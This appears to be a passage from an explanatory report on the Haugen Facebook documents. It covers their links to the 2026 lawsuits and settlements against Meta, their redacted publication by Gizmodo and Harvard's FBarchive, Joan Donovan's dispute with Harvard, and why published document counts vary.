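No Haugen document is known to have been an exhibit in any of the main 2026 cases, although some of those cases are linked to the leak.

| Case | How it ended | Known link to the Haugen documents |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Jury verdict against Meta and YouTube | Families in related cases cited them; no known use at trial |
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict, then a judge's order | No known use; some of the exhibits date from after Haugen left |
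| Breathitt County schools | Settlement before trial | No trial, so no trial exhibits |
| States' federal case, Oakland | Settlement during trial | The investigation followed the Facebook Files; no known use at trial |
| New Mexico, privacy | Jury verdict, then a penalty | Some claims covered similar subjects; no known use at trial |

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, brought the Los Angeles case, a bellwether trial in state court. The judge had let ten of eleven proposed experts testify about social media's effects but barred them all from discussing the companies' intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025). K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore had to prove what Meta knew through other evidence, such as internal records and company witnesses.

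Meta's main defence was that turmoil in K.G.M.'s family and school life had caused her distress, and it planned to call her therapists as witnesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026). Jurors rejected this defence on March 25, 2026. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), they separately found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. Records like Haugen's can help prove knowledge, but do little to prove cause. The jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube together, according to Associated Press' *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (2026). The verdict decides only K.G.M.'s case, although it may influence settlements in others.

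In the first of two stages in New Mexico's child-safety case, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. MLex reported that state lawyers contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with its internal research, much of it secret. Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had been.

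The judge then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge relied on the Surgeon General's public advisories and an addiction psychiatrist's testimony to find that problematic social media use was a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. Internal records supported the findings about what Meta had built and what its staff had noticed. In a June 2019 document, for instance, staff reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed "People You May Know" for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections", close to the 70% estimate in Haugen's documents.

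These two records date from Haugen's time at Facebook, but their exhibit numbers do not show whether she copied them too. The judge also cited an August 2022 presentation on late-night use, which Haugen cannot have copied because she had already left the company.

In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm, bringing the total to $942 million. Meta must also display information about its safety tools and run an educational campaign in the state. Fortune (2026) reported that federal privacy law prevented the judge from making Meta apply age-verification tools to children under 13. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

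### The settlements with schools and states

The first school-district case was due to go to trial in June 2026, but Breathitt County's schools settled in May with Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube for $27 million, of which Meta paid $9 million (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). No court has therefore decided whether the platforms caused that district's costs. The other five districts chosen for bellwether trials still had cases pending in August.

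The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. By then 29 states were taking part, compared with the 33 that filed the complaint in 2023. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first with their consumer protection claims, and the trial was also to cover all 29 states' claims under COPPA, the children's privacy law. The eight jurors were only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers was to make the final decision.

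Meta disputed the allegations and said it had listened to parents and worked with experts. Before trial, it told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, nearly its entire market value, and called that sum "untethered to any claimed violation". In the second week of the trial, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public although few teenagers used it.

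The two sides announced a settlement on August 26, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, and Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The payments run over 10 years. Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
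- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no public "like" counts on minors' posts
- no cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and may speak to the attorneys general. The settlement also prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Several of these terms match concerns in the states' complaints, including New Hampshire's allegation about cosmetic surgery filters. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the states' investigation followed the Facebook Files. This connects the leak to the case, but not to any particular exhibit.

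Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling privileged material, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Her approval makes the terms enforceable, but she did not find that Meta broke the law. The advisory jury gave no verdict, and Meta still denies the allegations. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid even a small chance of a ruinous penalty. Rule 408 generally bars other plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid, so the families and school districts still in court have to prove their own cases.

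### New Mexico's privacy verdict

New Mexico did not join the settlement, and on September 25, 2026, it won a separate case about Facebook users' privacy. The state had sued in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles. Jurors found more than 43 million violations of state consumer protection law, according to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026). Facebook's lawyers had called the state's evidence outdated. In October, Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal, according to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026).

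The state also accused Facebook of favouring certain accounts and letting violent or inaccurate posts spread. Those claims resemble what the Haugen documents revealed about hate speech and about cross-check, the program for prominent users, but the similarity doesn't prove that the state relied on the documents.

News reports disagree about what the jury decided on these claims. Schuettler wrote that jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. But Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026) describes the company as liable for deceiving users about both privacy and content. In his penalty ruling, Mathew wrote that Facebook had kept making public claims about misinformation, hate speech and "equal enforcement" after staff had found that it could not keep its promises. This does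 not show that the jury accepted the content claims, because a judge can weigh wider conduct when setting a penalty. Only the verdict form can settle the matter, but Schuettler's account is more specific because it identifies the claim that jurors rejected.

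## How the documents were redacted and opened to the public

Outside the courts, most people can read the Haugen documents only in two redacted collections. Gizmodo began publishing one in April 2022, and Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab opened the other, FBarchive, in October 2023. Both projects grew out of an argument in late 2021, when few people besides officials and journalists had copies.

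### The argument over access

Haugen entrusted the files to selected reporters instead of putting them all online herself. New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023) says she did this because the photographs were hard to search and contained details that identified Facebook employees. Reporters could sift through the files and keep those details out of print. That is a good argument against releasing unredacted files, but a weaker one for giving them only to reporters, because scholars can also keep employees' names private.

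Scholars soon asked for access to the documents. In Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), a group of them complained that they could not tell whether the leaked slides were based on fuller reports with research designs and statistical appendices. If a whistleblower leaked a drug company's trials, they wrote, nobody would show the results to journalists and officials but keep them from medical experts. They proposed that university ethics boards, which already protect study participants, oversee researchers' work with the documents. One of them co-led a research project with Facebook on the 2020 election, so the group had experience with the company's data but also a tie to the company.

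Bak-Coleman (2021), in *Journalists are exposing Facebook's problems. We'll need academics to solve them*, wanted experts to evaluate the findings before governments acted on them. The arguments over the one-in-three slide support this view, because the slide's headline left out conditions that a survey researcher would have asked about. Bak-Coleman conceded that there might be legal and privacy reasons for keeping academics out, and that even redacted copies needed careful handling.

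A few scholars received private offers of the files. Larsen (2022), in *'Information Pressures' and the Facebook Files*, drew on the experience of a small international team of journalism researchers who had received such an offer from a media organisation. Larsen called for guidelines and for academics to be open about what they were doing, but took no general position on using leaked data. Private offers tend to go to scholars who already know a journalist, so guidelines would also make access fairer.

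Journalists outside Europe and North America had a different complaint, about who could see the documents. Gizmodo estimated in November 2021 that some 300 journalists had access and that most were Western. Yet the documents mention at least 95 countries, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, and one 2021 slideshow stated that "most of our integrity systems" worked much less well outside the United States. A reporter in Ethiopia or Myanmar would know the language and politics behind a document about violent posts there. Giving more newsrooms access would have exposed few additional junior employees, because their names were already redacted in the copies for Congress.

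Facebook's methods for catching traffickers and propagandists were harder to redact than names, because a whole document may describe those methods. Gizmodo did not want to give criminals and spies "a roadmap" for getting around Facebook's controls. A spammer who knows how many violations lead to a ban can stop one violation short. This is a reason to withhold some documents from the public, but not from researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

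Even with complete access, scholars would have had only what Haugen happened to photograph. In a piece published by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022), researchers called leaks "ad hoc and intermittent" and argued that the law should require companies to open their data.

### Gizmodo's publication

Gizmodo got its copies of the documents through Congress and set out to publish as many as it safely could. It recruited six outside advisers, who helped review and redact the files. They came from four universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, and had expertise in computer security, privacy, data ethics and the media. Gizmodo also decided that local experts should review any document about another country, and gave the advisers the job of finding these experts.

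Cameron and colleagues write that the project withheld private details about low-level employees and about users who appeared in Facebook's studies and discussions. It also withheld some of the methods Meta uses against sex trafficking, disinformation and voter manipulation. Staff and advisers checked each document several times and planned to start with those that needed the fewest redactions.

Gizmodo planned to add documents every week, according to Popular Science, but it published nine batches in 14 months. The first, on April 18, 2022, had 28 documents on the 2020 election, Donald Trump and the Capitol riot. Later batches covered subjects such as ranking, climate change, Covid-19 and teenagers. The last batch in the changelog, dated June 15, 2023, had 11 documents on political polarisation. The batches contain 180 documents in total, about 14% of the more than 1,300 that Gizmodo says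 Haugen shared.

Those 180 documents are not a representative sample. Gizmodo's index has 11 subject headings, and none is for human trafficking or for any country outside the United States, although Haugen's complaints to the SEC featured both prominently. This is what one would expect if the easiest documents were published first and the rest never followed. However, the advisers did not rule out every document about enforcement. The index includes one on how many "strikes" Facebook allowed for various kinds of harmful content.

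### How FBarchive works

FBarchive is much larger, with roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, the earliest from 2016. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor known for her work on data privacy, leads the project. Her lab gave some researchers access starting in May 2023 and opened the archive to everyone on October 18, 2023.

Readers need a free account to view a document. The search bar accepts the operators "and", "or" and "not", and readers can bookmark pages or add their own tags to them. A glossary explains Facebook's jargon, such as "audience problem", the company's term for a years-long fall in the number of posts.

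The lab blacked out the names of people who would probably expect privacy, such as software engineers outside top management. It left in the names of politicians, celebrities and senior executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, so readers can search for them.

Sweeney said that the lab also invited Meta to review the archive a few weeks before the public launch, to raise security and privacy concerns and suggest redactions. Meta asked for more than 800, and the team made about 160, according to a Harvard spokesman quoted in WBUR's *Joan Donovan files whistleblower complaint against Harvard*. Nearly all of the 160 removed the names of low-level employees or people outside the company. It is unclear what the rejected requests covered.

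A reader who wants to know how Instagram tested hiding the number of "likes" on a post could log in and search for "Daisy and teens", because staff called the test Project Daisy. One result should be "Teen Mental Health SEC Disclosure Set 2, Part 1", a file that Harvard researchers cite for the project. The reader could look up unfamiliar terms in the glossary, tag useful pages "likes" and note the file's reference, odoc9178301w32, so that others can find it. As its title suggests, the file is part of a set that accompanied one of Haugen's SEC complaints, so the reader would still have to work out which study each page belongs to.

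The archive also preserves colleagues' reactions, which help show whether an employee's complaint was unusual. When the chief technology officer asked staff what was slowing them down, one replied that the company rewarded "heroes" more than people who prevented a crisis. New America found that this post had nearly 900 likes, which suggests the view was common.

### What researchers have done with it

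A working paper from Harvard's Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative draws on FBarchive to describe all 19 internal studies that accompanied the SEC complaint about teenagers. By its count, the studies contain 70 separate recommendations on product features, moderation and education.

The paper's main example is Project Daisy. In the Instagram test, users could see the likes on their own posts but not on other people's. Likes became less important to users, and those who tried the feature noticed "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". But revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9 percentage points), and popular posts became harder to spot. In March 2020, Meta's researchers leaned towards launching it on Instagram but called the decision "a judgment call". Instagram launched the feature in May 2021 as an option that was off by default.

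The working paper concludes that Meta put its commercial interests first. An internal document partly supports this. It shows that staff considered blocking the launch for missing commercial targets, including revenue, but not that revenue decided the matter. Instagram said some users found the change annoying, and the test had found a real drawback. Under the states' 2026 settlement, Meta has to hide like counts on minors' posts anyway.

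The working paper also mentions a team at Oxford University that was checking how well the internal studies support a link between Meta's platforms and teenagers' well-being. It is unclear whether FBarchive was still open to new users in late 2026.

### Joan Donovan's complaint against Harvard

Joan Donovan, a sociologist who studies online misinformation, helped start FBarchive and later accused Harvard of closing her research project to please donors with ties to Meta. She worked at the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre in Harvard's Kennedy School, from 2018 to August 2023. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that had represented Haugen, set out the accusation that November in *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023).

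Donovan traces her troubles to October 29, 2021, when she told a council of Kennedy School donors that Haugen's files were "the most important documents in internet history". She says Elliot Schrage, a council member and former head of communications and policy at Facebook, objected angrily and took over the discussion. Ten days later the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, emailed her pointed questions about her research. In December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for a centre on artificial intelligence. In August 2022 Elmendorf told Donovan that he was winding down her project.

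Elmendorf also had personal ties to Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer for most of this period. He had been her undergraduate adviser, and he attended her wedding four days before he told Donovan of his decision. Sandberg gave the Kennedy School more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018, according to Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown*.

Harvard called the allegations false. The Kennedy School said its rules require a faculty member to lead every research project, that Donovan was staff, and that it had looked for a faculty leader without success. It denied firing her and said it had received none of the $500 million. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it was not involved in her departure. Sweeney wrote that "Meta exerted no influence over FBarchive" and described the complaint as full of falsehoods, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Disinformation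 researcher says Harvard pushed her out to protect Meta*.

The emails in the complaint give Donovan some support. Elmendorf wrote that "someone pointed out to me" how little the centre's misinformation journal had published about Facebook. In November 2021, Sweeney suggested that the archive's website should stop listing Donovan's group, so that Facebook could not "claim bias before we even do anything". In April 2022, Sweeney drafted a note for Elmendorf to share with Schrage and Sandberg, arguing that Facebook might benefit most from the archive. Donovan does not know whether Sweeney sent it. The emails show that FBarchive's team worried about how Facebook would react, but they contain no instruction from Meta.

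The Chronicle of Higher Education investigated in 2024, and HotAir's *Leading Misinformation Expert Accused of Misinformation* (2024) reprints long passages of its article. The Kennedy School gave the Chronicle's reporter a video of the donors' meeting that contradicts Donovan's account. Schrage spoke for three minutes and said he disagreed with much of the discussion, but did not bring up the leaked files. Donovan then answered for five and a half minutes without interruption. Her lawyer suggested that someone might have edited the video. Donovan stood by her declaration and told the reporter, "I didn't make up anything."

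The video damages Donovan's reliability as a witness to that meeting, but it can't show why Elmendorf closed the project ten months later. In CJR's *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023), Donovan argued that the result was the same whether Meta pressed the dean or he expected rich donors to be upset. The second explanation could be true even if Meta gave no instruction, but it rests on a guess about Elmendorf's motives. According to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder*, the US Education Department would not say whether it was investigating, and the Massachusetts attorney general's office said it was reviewing the complaint. Neither is known to have reached a finding.

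FBarchive opened, but Donovan says it is less extensive than she had planned. She wanted to run workshops and work with the press to explain what the documents contained. Sweeney told her that the archive's Privacy and Safety Board had decided to keep commentary separate, and that anyone could hold workshops or write about the contents elsewhere.

The two sides also disagree about how the documents reached Harvard. FBarchive's history page describes an "anonymous drop" to Sweeney's lab, which GIJN dates to November 2021. Donovan calls this false and says she obtained the files herself. On October 16, 2021, she emailed Sweeney that a person, whose name is redacted in the complaint, had the files, and she proposed making a searchable archive. The email is good evidence that the idea was Donovan's and that she knew of a source before November. Sweeney later acknowledged to her that "the concept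 starts with Frances and you". The lab's own copy may still have arrived separately, or "anonymous" may mean only that the lab won't name the person who delivered it.

### How many documents there are

Published counts of the Haugen documents range from 800 to 2,000, largely because people have counted different things.

| Count | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20,000 | Photographs of a screen | FBarchive's history page, quoted by Whistleblower Aid |
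| More than 2,000 | PDF files containing those photographs | The same page |
| More than 1,300 | Documents that Haugen shared with Congress and journalists | Cameron and colleagues |
| More than 800 | Documents in FBarchive | GIJN |
| 180 | Documents that Gizmodo published | Gizmodo's changelog, added up |

The number of photographs is the most consistent figure, since New America and WBUR also give about 20,000. The number of documents depends on where the person sorting the photographs decides that one document ends and the next begins. A long slide deck may fill several PDF files, and a single file may contain several posts. The lab probably combined its 2,000 files into about 800 documents, while Gizmodo divided its set differently, but neither has published a list that reconciles the two counts. The difference between the counts therefore does not show that FBarchive lacks 500 documents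 that Gizmodo has.

### Court records and public collections

FBarchive opened six days before 33 states sued Meta on October 24, 2023. Haugen's lawyers had shared documents directly with state officials two years earlier, so the states' investigation did not depend on the archive. Readers can use it to check a quotation in a complaint against the original page. Its reference numbers differ from the Bates numbers that lawyers use, so readers have to search for the document's title or a distinctive phrase.

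No similar collection is known for the exhibits from the 2026 trials, and the states' settlement is not known to require Meta to publish any of them. The 1998 tobacco settlement, by contrast, required cigarette companies to put documents from their lawsuits online. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps millions of them in a searchable library.

Older Facebook court records are easier to find than the newer exhibits. The Zuckerberg Files, a digital archive run by Michael Zimmer, one of Gizmodo's advisers, describes about 7,000 pages connected to a lawsuit by the app developer Six4Three, including about 4,000 pages of internal Facebook communications. NBC News and other outlets published these pages in 2019, two years before Haugen's disclosures, and they are not part of her documents. To read the newer exhibits, people have to search each court's records separately, along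 with the complaints that attorneys general have posted.
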